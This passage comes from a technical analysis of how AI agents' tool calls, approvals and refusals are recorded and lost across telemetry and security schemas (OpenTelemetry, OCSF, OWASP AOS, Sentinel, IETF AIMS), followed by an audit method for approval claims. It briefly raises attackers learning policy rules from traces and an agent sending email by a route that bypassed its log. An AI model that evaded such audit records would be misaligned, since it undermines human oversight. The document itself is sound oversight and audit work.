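Objections to that proposal concerned its placement and neutrality. One reviewer wanted product names removed so that the standard wouldn't appear to favour one set of detection rules. The fields had already moved out of the `gen_ai` group after earlier feedback, because some detection tools watch agents without handling model calls. Trask, a project member, then explained that OpenTelemetry doesn't generally use this type of proposal for semantic conventions and suggested the new repository. eeee2345 closed the proposal that day to continue there. The proposal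 cites issue 95 in the new repository, which is about approval of tool calls, as the reason for including "ask".

### Why a telemetry standard might leave verdicts out

Leaving approvals out is defensible because companies disagree about what counts as approval and their products are still changing. Codex, for example, went from two sources for a decision to three within about six months. If OpenTelemetry had standardised a single `approved` field in 2025, the field could have hidden the difference between a person's answer, a saved rule and an automated reviewer's decision in every product that adopted it.

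Engineers also routinely shorten, sample and delete telemetry, so an official approval field could encourage auditors to rely on data that nobody had kept for audits. Anyone who can open a trace would also see the policy details in it, and attackers could use them to learn which rules to avoid. Nick-heo-eg's proposal left out policy logic and the reasons for decisions.

These arguments don't fully explain the present gap. OpenTelemetry already has a place for evaluators' scores, although, as Wang notes, it doesn't perform any evaluation itself. It could record somebody else's approval the same way. A more modest option is a field for the identifier of an approval record that another system keeps. For tx-19, the span would then contain "g-5531" but not whether the grant was valid, which the auditor could look up on the authorization server. That would restore the link between the trace and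 the approval while avoiding most of the problems with a verdict field.

### Old and new versions in use together

The conventions have changed a good deal since 2024. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system`, the field for the model provider, with `gen_ai.provider.name`. It also put messages into three fields, for system instructions, input and output. Earlier versions used a separate event for each message, which made long conversations hard to search, according to Greptime.

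One of the provider values changed along with the field name, so renaming the field isn't enough to convert old records. The value for the company xAI went from `xai` in the old list of providers to `x_ai` in the new one. A mapping that renames the field and copies the value will produce `gen_ai.provider.name` = `xai`. OpenTelemetry allows custom values for providers that aren't on the list, so a simple data type check won't flag the old value, and a search for `x_ai` will miss those records.

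Version 1.38 added the evaluation event, and version 1.41 added a separate span for workflows, which follow steps that a developer has laid out in advance. Version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools on other servers. Before these conventions, according to Greptime, the agent produced one trace and the tool's server another, with nothing to join them. Now the server's span sits beneath the agent's if both sides pass on the trace identifier. Otherwise, the agent's request is still not linked to the server's work.

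OpenTelemetry didn't want these changes to break existing dashboards. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says that libraries using version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old fields by default. A user gets the new ones by setting an environment variable, `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN`, to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. Two teams can therefore run the same release of the same library and produce different records. NewReleases' *opentelemetry-instrumentation-google-genai 0.4b0* describes a release of the library for Google's models in which the new event for chat history appears only when the variable is set to that value.

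Supporting both versions can cause further loss. NVIDIA's guardrails software has one branch of code for the old message events and another for the new fields. The branch for the old events has a fixed list of roles, such as user and assistant, and silently skips messages from any other role, including `function`, so someone reading the trace can't tell that a message is missing.

In 2026 OpenTelemetry moved the AI conventions to their own repository so that they could develop on a separate schedule. Version 1.42.0 of the main conventions, released in June, marked the old definitions as moved, and the 1.41 series was the last to contain them. Wang reports that as of 21 August the new repository had no official release and the conventions still had "Development" status, which means that names and structures can change.

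A June copy of the new repository's front page lists OpenTelemetry's schema URL as "TODO". This URL identifies which version of the conventions a record follows. Without a release or a schema URL, a company that adopts the latest fields has to note for itself which state of the repository it used.

People are adopting the conventions anyway. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reports that Anthropic began offering OpenTelemetry traces from its developer platform in public beta in October 2026. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents write the monitoring code for a framework. A tool called Weaver checks the resulting telemetry against the conventions, and engineers review the code. Weaver can find a misspelled field or a wrong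 type, but the engineers would have to notice the token count of 100 in the earlier example, because its name and type would be correct.

### Rival vocabularies

OpenTelemetry's names compete with others. OpenInference comes from Arize AI, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI applications, and also uses OpenTelemetry's data format. The Vercel AI SDK, a library for building AI applications in TypeScript, has had its own names too. The same tool call looks like this in each:

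| | OpenTelemetry | OpenInference | Vercel AI SDK 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a tool call | `gen_ai.operation.name` = execute_tool | `openinference.span.kind` = TOOL | Span named `ai.toolCall` |
| Tool's name | `gen_ai.tool.name` | `tool.name` | `ai.toolCall.name` |
| Arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | `input.value` | `ai.toolCall.args` |
| Are arguments recorded by default? | No | Yes | Yes, once telemetry is on |

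Differences in field names are easy to fix, since a short program can convert them. Without conversion, searches miss records. Anhaia's *GenAI Semantic Conventions in 2026* describes a dashboard that looks for `gen_ai.request.model` and misses every span from a library that writes `llm.model_name`. The last row of the table shows a bigger obstacle. After conversion, all three records have a field for arguments, but OpenTelemetry's may be empty, which could mean that the tool took no arguments or that nobody recorded them.

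Elastic, whose Elasticsearch database many companies use for logs, has its own Elastic Common Schema. Its `gen_ai` fields mostly have the same names as OpenTelemetry's, so a mapping between them is simple to write. But Elastic and OpenTelemetry publish on different schedules, so a field with the same name in both may have an older definition in one of them.

More meaning is lost when a monitoring platform accepts spans in every vocabulary and sorts them into a few types of its own, such as agent, model, tool and other.

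| Incoming spans | Platform's type | What the type no longer shows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry `execute_tool`, OpenInference TOOL, Vercel `ai.toolCall` | Tool | Very little |
| MCP client span and MCP server span for one call | Tool | That there was one call, not two |
| Vercel's span for a whole request and its span for each model call inside it | Model | Which span contains the other's token counts |
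| OpenInference GUARDRAIL, EVALUATOR and CHAIN; Microsoft's guardrail span | Other | Whether a check could block the action, only scored it, or was an ordinary step |

This mapping works well for finding out whether a tool ran. It doesn't show whether anything checked the call before it ran, because the platform labels both a guardrail that could have stopped the email and an evaluator that graded its style as "other", although the source vocabulary distinguished them. An auditor can still recover the difference if the platform also keeps the original attributes and the report uses them rather than the type alone.

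Tool definitions can lose detail before they reach any platform. JamesNK reported to OpenTelemetry that its conventions gave an example of how to describe a function but no guidance for other kinds of tool. Microsoft's AI library for .NET recorded only the type of those other tools, because its developers were waiting for the standard instead of guessing.

### Missing content and colliding names

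OpenTelemetry leaves message content out by default. *Semantic conventions for generative AI events*, an older version of the specification, gives privacy, size and performance as the reasons. A company that wants the content can put it on the span, where anyone with access to the trace can read it, or keep it in separate storage and put only a reference on the span. Separate storage lets the company restrict access to the messages without hiding the rest of the trace. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry recommends this option for sensitive data and large volumes.

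The default is reasonable, but it can omit an approval from the trace. Some agents ask for permission in the conversation itself, and the user types "yes, send it". That reply is the only evidence of approval, and it exists in the trace only as message content. Storing messages separately helps if they are kept as long as the trace. If a company deletes messages after 30 days and keeps spans for a year, an auditor in month six will find a reference to a deleted message. Libraries may also shorten messages, so a recorded conversation could stop before the approval.

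A user's prompt text can be lost even when someone has turned on content recording. Claude Code's event for a new prompt has a field called `prompt`, which can hold the user's text, and another called `prompt.id`, which links the prompt to later events. OpenTelemetry treats these as two unrelated names. Some storage systems, including Elasticsearch with its usual settings, treat the dot as nesting and turn `prompt.id` into an object called `prompt` with an `id` inside it. But `prompt` can't be both an object and text. Depending on the system and the software that feeds it, the text may be lost, the whole record may be rejected, or one of the fields may be renamed.

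If the text is lost and the identifier survives, an auditor can follow a prompt to every tool call it led to but can't read what the user asked for. The record looks the same as one from a company that never turned on prompt recording. OpenTelemetry's own conventions contain a similar pair in the deprecated field `gen_ai.prompt`, which held text, and the current field `gen_ai.prompt.name`. A database that receives old records from one application and new ones from another could have the same collision. Administrators can prevent it by storing dotted names as they are or by renaming one of the fields before storage.

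### Sampling

Large systems produce more traces than companies want to pay for, so many keep only a sample. In head sampling, the software decides whether to keep a trace when it begins. OpenTelemetry lists five attributes of an agent span that can matter for this decision: the operation, provider, model, server address and port. All five are available at the start, but the decision can't account for later events, such as a person refusing a tool call.

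Suppose a company runs an agent 10,000 times in a month, a person refuses a call in 20 of those runs, and head sampling keeps a random 10% of traces. On average, two of the 20 traces are kept, and there is about a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) that none are. An analyst can still estimate how common refusals are from the sample, but an auditor who asks about one particular payment has a 90% chance of finding that its trace was not kept.

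With tail sampling, a company decides whether to keep a trace after the trace is complete, which lets it keep every trace with an error and a small share of the others. It could also keep every trace with a refusal, but OpenTelemetry's AI conventions have no field that identifies refusals, so the company would have to base its sampling rule on each product's own events.

Sampling usually applies to traces and not to logs. Claude Code and Codex both send their approval decisions as log events, so a decision can remain after sampling has discarded its trace. The auditor would then have the decision without the surrounding steps. A company that needs approvals for audit can send those events to separate storage before sampling, along with the call identifiers and arguments needed to interpret them.

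## Agent actions recast as security events in OCSF, OWASP AOS and Microsoft Sentinel

The security database in the email example is a SIEM (security information and event management system). Its events come from laptops, login servers, cloud services and agents, and the security team converts them to one format so it can search them together. This conversion turned "granted" into approved=true. It can also change who seems to have carried out an action.

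Security teams convert their logs so that they can compare events from different products. VentureBeat's *OCSF explained* gives the example of an employee who logs in from San Francisco at 10:00 and opens a cloud resource from New York at 10:02, which may mean that someone has stolen the employee's password. The two events come from products that name and arrange their fields differently, so a program can compare them only after someone has matched the fields for user, time and place.

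The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is an open-source format for security events. AWS and Splunk announced it in August 2022, and it joined the Linux Foundation in 2024. According to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, member states of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN body, backed it in December 2025 for ratification as an international standard.

### How OCSF builds an event

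An OCSF event belongs to an event class, which is a set of fields for one type of activity, such as a login or an email. In version 1.0.0, each class has a number, and a second number identifies the activity within it (Agbabian, 2024). Class 6003, API Activity, is for calls to a software interface, and its activity numbers include 1 for create, 2 for read, 3 for update and 4 for delete. OCSF multiplies the class number by 100 and adds the activity number to get the event type, so 600302 is an API call that reads something.

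Fixed numbers make searching easier, but no list covers every value a source might contain. OCSF's lists therefore normally include 0 for "Unknown" and 99 for "Other". A mapper, the person or program that converts the event, uses "Other" when the source's value isn't on the list, and must then write the original value in a text field beside the number. The mapper uses "Unknown" when the source doesn't supply a required value.

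Recording a missing approval as "Unknown" is much better than recording it as approved=false, because "Unknown" doesn't imply that anyone refused. However, "Unknown" is also the default, so an analyst who finds it can't tell whether the source lacked the information or the mapper never looked for it.

A profile adds the same group of fields to several classes. The Security Control profile, for example, adds a disposition, the outcome of an activity, such as "Blocked" or "Delayed". OCSF also has an optional `unmapped` field, which can hold source fields that have no place in the schema, and an optional `raw_data` field, which can hold the original event as text.

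Agbabian notes that OCSF has to keep its required fields to a minimum because products report different things about the same behaviour. Few products report an approval, so a general security format was unlikely to require one.

### The AI profile of March 2026

Version 1.8.0 of OCSF, released on 16 March 2026, includes a profile called `ai_operation`. The profile adds one object (a group of related fields) for the AI model and another, `message_context`, for the exchange the model took part in. `message_context` can hold a conversation identifier, the application and service involved, token counts and a role. Tenzir, a security data company, lists the possible roles in its copy of the OCSF documentation (*message context*) as user, assistant, tool, agent, orchestrator and retriever, plus "Unknown" and "Other".

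These fields suit a security investigation. If a support bot starts revealing internal guidance, a jump in its token count could mean that someone fed it a large hidden prompt. The fields are less useful to an auditor, because neither object has a field for an approval or an approver. The role field can show that a message came from a human, but not which human.

The profile is also limited to three event classes. lmodel's *AiOperationProfile*, from a project that republishes OCSF in another modelling language, lists them as API Activity, Datastore Activity and Process Activity. Email Activity isn't among them, which is a problem for tx-19, the agent's email. If a mapper records it as an API call, the event can include the AI fields but has no standard field for the recipient. If the mapper records it as an email, the event has a recipient field but can't use the AI profile. Writing two events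 would keep the AI fields and the recipient, but a simple count would then show two actions.

The development text for version 1.9.0 doesn't change any of this. In lmodel's *MessageContext*, which follows that text, the object has the same fields as before, and the profile still covers the same three classes. The final version could differ, which would affect anyone already using the draft, such as users of NuGet's *Ocsf.Schema 1.9.0*, a third-party code library from March 2026 whose sample event is labeled "1.9.0-dev".

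In OCSF, the `agent` object describes a sensor installed on a computer, such as software that detects attacks or makes backups, not an AI agent. Anyone who mapped an AI agent to this object because the names matched would add it to the company's list of security sensors.

### A planning agent in the user field

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has an Agent Observability Standard (AOS) that converts agent activity to OCSF. OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* gives three example events, all in the API Activity class. In the third, a planning agent hands a task to another agent:

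| Field | Value | Meaning for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| `activity_id` and `activity_name` | 1, "Agent Request" | The number means "create" in this class, but the label says something else |
| `actor.user.name` | PlannerAgent | The "user" is a program |
| `actor.user.type_id` and `type` | 99, "AI Agent" | OCSF has no number for this type of user |
| `api.operation` | task_delegation | One party passed work to another |
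| `src_endpoint` and `dst_endpoint` | PlannerAgent, ExecutorAgent | The work went from the first agent to the second |
| `trace` | Trace and span identifiers | Other events with the same identifiers belong to the same job |
| `unmapped.aos` | Session, model and reasoning, among other details | OWASP's own fields, outside the schema |

OCSF's rules allow an agent in the user field. The user object describes a "user/person or a security principal", according to Tenzir's copy of the documentation, and a security principal can be any account that a system gives access to. The permitted types are regular user, admin, system account and service account, along with "Unknown" and "Other". None of the first four describes an AI agent, so OWASP correctly chose "Other" and wrote "AI Agent" beside it.

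The trouble comes when someone searches for what users did. Suppose alvarez opens three customer records by hand, then asks OWASP's other example agent, CustomerServiceAgent, to look up forty more. With the agent in the user field, as in OWASP's examples, a search of the 43 events gives these results:

| Search | Events found |
|---|---|
| Any user | 43, from two "users" |
| User is alvarez | 3 |
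| User type is "regular user" | 3 |
| User type is "Other" | 40 |

An auditor checking whether alvarez looked at too many records would find three. The auditor can easily exclude the agent from the count of users, but no search of the standard fields connects the agent's forty lookups to alvarez. In a real database, the last search could also return unrelated accounts, because 99 covers every type that isn't on the list.

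The person who delegated the work barely appears in OWASP's examples. Two of them include the sentence "User requested customer information" in a reasoning field under `unmapped`, with no name or account number. The planner example doesn't mention a user. Its reasoning, "Task requires specialized database access", explains only why the planner passed the task on.

An auditor might still find the person through the session identifier, if the agent's own platform recorded who started the session. But the three examples keep that identifier in three different places:

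- `unmapped.aos.context.session.id`
- `actor.session.uid`
- `unmapped.aos.agent_context.session.id`

A search written for one example would miss the sessions in the other two, even though all three come from the same page.

OWASP also gives the wrong activity number in two examples where an agent reads from a database. Both have activity 1, which means "create", so someone searching for API calls that read data would miss them. OWASP could have followed OCSF's convention by using 2 for these reads and 99 for the planner's request, with "Agent Request" as the label. A check of permitted values wouldn't catch the error, because 1 is on the list.

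A better OCSF mapping could also use the actor object's application name, with alvarez as the user and CustomerServiceAgent as the application. All 43 events would then appear under alvarez, and the 40 from the agent would also carry its name. An analyst would have to check both fields to avoid blaming alvarez for lookups that the agent chose to make.

Snowflake, a cloud database company, records agents separately from users. Snowflake's *ACCESS_HISTORY view* (2026) describes a column, added in August, that lists the agents that accessed data on a user's behalf, from the nearest to the one at the top of the chain. The column is empty if no agent took part. This design would handle the planner and its executor well, but Snowflake omits the names and identifiers of agents from outside its platform.

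### One refused email

Refusals show more clearly what OCSF's standard fields can hold. Suppose alvarez asks the document agent to email a contract to an outside address. Company policy requires a manager's approval for that, so the agent's software sends chen a prompt at 14:02. Chen doesn't reply, and the software refuses the call at 14:17. Its log entry contains the decision "approval required and not granted", separate fields for the policy and the approver, and the text message "No reply from chen in 15 minutes."

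The table shows where a mapper could put each fact when converting the entry to an API Activity event. A vendor tag here means a field that the vendor named and the mapper keeps under `unmapped`.

| Fact | Place in the event | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tried to use its email tool | `api.operation` = send_email | Standard field |
| Alvarez asked for the email | `actor.user` | Standard field, unless the agent is already there |
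| The document agent made the call | `actor.app_name` | Standard field |
| The email didn't go out | Action "Denied", disposition "Blocked" | Standard fields |
| The outside-email policy applied | Policy in the authorization object | Standard field |
| The policy required approval | `approval.required` = true | Vendor tag |
| The prompt went to chen | `approval.approver` = chen | Vendor tag |
| Recipient and attachment | Tool arguments | Vendor tag |
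| Chen never replied | The text message | Free text |

The standard fields show that something stopped the email. The value "Denied" comes from *API Activity*, an OCSF-based data model from the search company Query, which also permits "Allowed", "Observed" and "Modified". But the standard fields would hold the same values if chen had said no, or if the policy had banned outside email without asking anyone. They therefore fail the preservation test for the question "did a person refuse this?" The full event passes, but only because it includes the vendor tag and the message.

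The authorization object offers a partial workaround. Its decision field accepts any text, although Tenzir gives "allowed" and "denied" as examples, so a mapper could copy "approval required and not granted" into this standard field word for word. But another vendor might write "denied" or "approval timeout" for the same outcome, and an analyst would have to know every vendor's phrase to find every case.

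Adding a value for approvals doesn't help if the mapping doesn't use it. In lavkushry's *event schema*, from a small project, every event must have a decision of "allow", "deny" or "require_approval". The project assigns "allow" to all events from outside systems, on the grounds that they are observations and not authorizations. If chen's company sent its log there, the refused email would be recorded as "allow". Query's "Observed" is a more accurate value for an event whose outcome the receiving system doesn't know.

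Vendor tags are also at risk when the event moves to a second database. In Tenzir's documentation, the contents of `unmapped` aren't part of the schema, so the next mapper has no definitions for them. The text in `raw_data` can also change. According to Google Cloud's *Change log for OCSF*, Google's converter extracts fields from `raw_data` and flattens nested ones by joining their names with underscores.

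Under that rule, `approval.required` from the refused email becomes `approval_required`. If another vendor already has a single field called `approval_required`, the two fields now have the same name, even if the vendors meant different things by it. An analyst could separate them by product, but only after noticing that they share a name.

### The same questions in Microsoft Sentinel

Microsoft Sentinel is a SIEM with its own common format. Its schema for agent events, at version 0.1.0, has separate fields for the acting agent, the agent that receives the work and the user. The planner's request would have PlannerAgent as the source agent, ExecutorAgent as the target agent and alvarez as the user. Searching agent events for the username alvarez would then find the forty lookups that OWASP's arrangement separates from that user.

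An event in Microsoft Sentinel's agent schema names the user only if whoever writes the conversion fills in the username. Microsoft recommends including the source agent's name and identifier but makes every user field optional, so an event with no user is still valid. The agent schema also has no field for the type of user, although Sentinel's general guidance on users defines one. If a service account appears as the user, an analyst may have only the account's name to go on in working out that it isn't a person.

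| Audit question | OWASP's examples in OCSF | Sentinel's agent schema |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | User field | Source agent fields |
| Who asked for the action? | At most the word "User" in free text | User fields, all optional |
| Who approved it? | No field | No field |
| Was the approver a person or a program? | No field | No field |
| What exactly did the agent try to do? | Operation in a standard field; arguments under `unmapped` | Tool name in a standard field; other request details as text |
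| Did anyone or anything refuse it? | Not shown, but OCSF has "Denied" | Error or result details, as text |

Sentinel's schema is clearly better than OCSF at showing who asked, but worse at showing refusals. It has no fixed list of outcomes for agent events, so the refused email would have to appear in a text field such as the original result details, and a search for refusals would have to include every product's own wording. Microsoft also decided against a fixed list of event types, because agents can perform so many actions and agent technology is still changing. That decision avoids errors like OWASP's "create".

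For tx-19, Sentinel could record alvarez as the user but has no field for the approval or for grant g-5531. Even a schema made for agents could therefore lead to the same mistaken report as in the email example.

### The case for a common format

Converting logs is still useful to security teams despite these gaps. Without a common format, a company with five agent products would need five searches, written by people who know all five vocabularies. With one, an analyst can search once for "Denied", get the refused calls from every product, and then open each vendor's tags to find out who or what refused. When the standard fields are used as an index in this way, losing the reason for a refusal does little harm as long as the event keeps the tags or can be traced to the original record.

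An AI system can misinterpret OCSF data even when the data follows OCSF's definitions. The user field in OWASP's planner example follows its definition exactly, but an AI system that took "user" to mean a person would still count the agent's work as a person's. This contradicts AWS's article on OCSF, which says that AI systems investigating an incident don't misinterpret OCSF data, because its definitions are consistent. AWS, which sells services built on OCSF, also says that connecting a new source can take hours instead of weeks. That is plausible for common sources, but a fast connection doesn't show that the mapping is right.

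OCSF's supporters can also point out that the format is easy to extend. A vendor can define new fields, profiles and event classes and reserve a number range for them in a public registry. OWASP's examples put the agent details under `unmapped` instead, where no definition governs them. An extension could contain a proper approval profile with these fields:

- the approver, and whether the approver is a person, a saved rule or an automated reviewer
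- the outcome, with separate values for "refused" and "no reply"
- the action and recipient that the approval covers
- when the approval expires
- the number of the grant, if a separate server issued one

A profile can apply to several classes, so a mapper could record tx-19 as an email and still include the approval. Software could check that the approver's type was one of the permitted values, which it can't do for an undefined tag. According to lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, OCSF also has an object for recording which mapping produced an event, so an auditor could see which rules a converter had used.

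But an extension helps with cross-vendor search only if the vendors share it. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each defined their own approval profile, an analyst would again have to learn three vocabularies for the most important part of the record. Agbabian describes a solution: an extension starts as an experiment and later moves into the core schema. The vendors would first have to agree on whether a match with a saved rule counts as a person's approval.

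## Checking a claim that a person approved every action

An auditor and a company can agree on what counts as a person's approval for one claim at a time, before anyone reads the logs and without waiting for vendors to agree on a definition. Zhao and colleagues propose a method for this and apply it to the invented firm whose document agent sent tx-19. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Two auditors could read the same logs and reach opposite conclusions about that claim, because one might accept a confirmation in the agent's chat window while the other required a grant.

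### Four things to settle first

Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, a decision rule, and the records that the auditor needs and can get from named writers. The firm's claim specifies almost none of these, so they rewrite it.

| Element | The firm's sentence | The rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | None | P-7, version 3: before the email goes out, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names its recipient and attachment hash |
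| Actions and period | "Every external email" | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm, 1–31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | None | Agent's log (the agent), grant log (the authorization server), delivery log (the mail gateway) |
| Decision rule | None | Supported, contradicted or undecidable, as defined below |

The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments and allows approval in batches. It is also stricter in one respect, because only a grant counts as approval. If alvarez answers "yes" in the chat window and the agent sends the file, the firm's sentence is arguably true but the rewritten claim is false. An auditor therefore needs to report the terms of P-7 along with the verdict, or readers will apply the verdict to the firm's sentence.

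The method adapts a first step from assurance engagements, in which a practitioner checks an organisation's statement. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for engagements other than audits and reviews of past financial information, the practitioner must first find out whether suitable criteria exist and the evidence can be obtained. Zhao and colleagues leave out other parts of professional practice, including sampling and materiality (whether an error is big enough to matter). Under their rule, one violation in 10,000 emails contradicts the claim, just as a thousand would. That is correct for a claim about "every" email, but a manager deciding whether to keep using the agent would also want to know how many violations there were.

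### Three verdicts and five states of evidence

The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every email in scope and that each one complied with P-7. It is contradicted if the records show that any email in scope broke the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the record that would have settled it.

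A claim that a person approved every action is much easier to contradict than to support. Suppose the logs contain 400 such emails from March. If the grant log is complete, a single email with no matching grant contradicts the claim. To support it, the auditor must match all 400 emails to grants and also rule out any emails that nobody logged.

Zhao and colleagues check the March claim under five states of evidence. They made up the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't measure how often real firms would get each result.

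| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's list of tools and its approval settings | March claim undecidable |
| B | For tx-19, matching entries from the agent, the authorization server and the gateway | This email complied |
| C | For tx-23, a confirmation and a delivery, but no grant in a complete grant log | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
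| D | For tx-31, no grant number in the agent's log, and a lost grant log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

The settings in state A include an approval step, but they contain no emails, so they can't show what the agent sent in March or whether the approval step worked. A firm therefore can't use them alone to prove that people approve its emails. The settings do show that the agent could email any outside address, although its task involved only one outside lawyer.

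In state C, the agent emailed a file to press@example.net on 6 March. The agent's log has a confirmation under alvarez's account but no grant number. The gateway logged the delivery with a matching hash, and the server's log has no grant that covers it. The verdict means only that the approval P-7 requires didn't exist. Alvarez may well have wanted to send the file.

The grant log was complete for tx-23 but not for tx-31, so only tx-23's missing grant proves a violation. A collector can hide this difference by forwarding the surviving grants without noting that an hour of the log is missing. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting a lost log as a record-keeping failure, separate from the verdict on the emails.

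State E has three possible explanations. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same email account. No grant matches the email, so it would be a violation if the agent sent it, but the auditor can't tell whether it did. If the gateway had recorded which program connected to it, the auditor might have been able to tell.

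Nobody has yet tested the method on real or simulated logs. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with complete records that contain known violations, deleting fields or whole logs, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict. Someone could run the same test on translated records by passing the originals through a collector first.

### A confirmation and a grant

The verdict on tx-23 depends on the difference between a confirmation and a grant. P-7 builds on *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a general model of how organisations can identify agents, decide what they may access and keep records of it. AIMS relies on existing standards, chiefly OAuth, which lets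 a program use someone's account without that person's password.

When a user gives an agent access under OAuth, the process has four steps:

1. The agent sends the user to the authorization server, usually in a web browser.
2. The user signs in there and approves the access that the agent has requested.
3. The server sends the agent a code.
4. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token, which it presents to the service it wants to use.

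An agent can also obtain a token by signing in with its own credentials, without a person taking part. Both routes produce a valid token, so a log that records only "valid token" doesn't distinguish a user's approval from an agent's request for itself. Only the user's approval counts under P-7.

A confirmation takes place in the agent's own interface, without an authorization server. According to IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), the July revision of the same draft, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent must tie each one to a grant from the authorization server before it uses a protected resource. For example, the server can send a notification to the user's phone, where the user approves or denies the request. The server then receives the answer directly from the user, and the agent never handles the user's credentials.

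This arrangement doesn't yet suit every approval. The phone notification protocol assumes that the program starts the request, and the draft includes a warning that the protocol fits poorly when an agent needs an answer in the middle of a task. Claude Code and Codex ask most of their questions mid-task and log the answers only as confirmations.

Those entries still have some value. The AIMS rule concerns access to protected resources, such as a company's mail server. A coding agent may not need an authorization server's permission to delete a file on a developer's laptop, so a confirmation could be the best evidence available. If the agent's software works properly, the confirmation shows that the interface logged an answer under someone's account.

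A grant is stronger evidence about who approved what, but it doesn't show that the person understood the request. People can approve a grant as carelessly as they click through a prompt. One could object to P-7 that a person should approve each email separately. Zhao and colleagues reply that constant approvals may encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. They prefer one grant with a clear scope for a batch of emails, since an auditor can still check each email against it.

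### The missing arguments

AIMS has a minimum list of what an audit record must contain:

- the agent's identifier
- the user or system that the agent acted for, if any
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the authorization decision
- the time and an identifier for the request
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and its cause

The AIMS list doesn't include the action's arguments. An email to the firm's outside lawyer and an email to a newspaper could produce the same entry, apart from the time and the request identifier. An auditor with only these fields can't check P-7, which depends on the recipient and the attachment. OWASP asks for the arguments in its security guidance for agents, as Zhao and colleagues point out. The AIMS list also has no separate field for an approver. It has a field for the person the agent acted for, and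 the report template in the first email example treated that person as the approver.

Some of the missing detail may exist while the agent is working. AIMS describes short-lived transaction tokens tied to details such as the amount of a payment. If someone changes the amount, the token no longer works. But the IETF draft also refers services to existing security advice to log only the identifiers or hashes of tokens, so that whole tokens are harder to steal from a log. Months later, an auditor may have the identifier of an expired token but no way to find out what it covered, unless the issuing server kept the details.

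Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, proposes a record that would fill the gap. Before sending a request, the system signs a record containing a hash of the request's content. A second record, written afterwards, contains a hash of what the system actually sent. If the hashes match, the system sent the same content that was authorized. An auditor who also has the request can check its recipient and attachment against the hash.

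Munoz, who works for a company with its own version of this record, also maps each item on the AIMS list to a field. Two rows are weaker than they look:

| AIMS requires | Field in the proposed record | What the company's software does |
|---|---|---|
| User or system the agent acted for | `delegated_subject` | Leaves it empty |
| Risk assessment | Reason codes and routing data | Calculates no risk score |

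Munoz states both limits. Someone who copied only the first two columns into a compliance report would conclude that the software met every requirement. The mapping gives the correct place for the user's name, but an auditor would find nothing there.

By 9 September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Zhao and colleagues found the same gap in the new version's audit fields, and the passages they quote from it match the July text. According to the IETF's notes from a July meeting, several participants supported adoption, including some of the draft's authors, while one objected that the draft conflated definitions. Adoption means that the group will develop the text, but it doesn't make AIMS a finished standard or a legal requirement.

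The group's members know about the problem with arguments. On 1 September, Sangam Das started a thread on its mailing list about tying OAuth-authorized calls to specific tool-call arguments (IETF, 2026). A later version of AIMS could therefore add the arguments.

### Identical records, identical verdicts

Zhao and colleagues prove a short lemma about what an auditor cannot conclude from a set of records. They call a decision rule sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Suppose two possible histories of March would leave exactly the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. A sound rule cannot return either verdict from those records.

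A rule that reads those records gets the same input in both histories, so it must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the history where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

The proof holds however the rule works, so a more experienced auditor or a better AI model reading the same logs would face the same limit. The only remedy is another record that differs between the two histories.

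In the original example, the two histories leave the same records because the agent omits an email from its log. Translation can also make their records identical, even if the agent's log is complete and accurate. This happens when the mapping fails the preservation test for the claim, and then no sound rule that uses only the mapping's output can tell the two histories apart.

Take the email to press@example.net again, and suppose the firm's collector writes "granted" for a confirmation as well as for a grant.

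| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What alvarez did | Approved a grant for this recipient and file | Answered "yes" in the chat window |
| Agent's log | Has a grant number | Has only a confirmation |
| Security database | Actor alvarez; action "email sent"; approved=true | Actor alvarez; action "email sent"; approved=true |
| Did the email comply with P-7? | Yes | No |
| Verdict from all the original logs | Complied | Broke P-7 |
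| Verdict from the database alone | Undecidable | Undecidable |

In the second history, the original logs would have contradicted the March claim, but after translation a sound rule can only return "undecidable". The auditor then at least knows to ask for more records. A report template that treats approved=true as proof of compliance is more dangerous, because its unsound rule would mark the email as compliant in both histories.

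An auditor who gets the grant log and delivery log directly from their writers can still find the violation, because those logs contain the recipient and the hash. But companies often send mail gateway and authorization server logs to the same security database as their other logs. If one collector drops the recipients and hashes from all three logs, the auditor can no longer match a delivery to a grant. The collector is then effectively a fourth writer, which could misstate the records of the other three. If an auditor will receive translated records, the claim's list of writers should include the collector and the version of its mapping.

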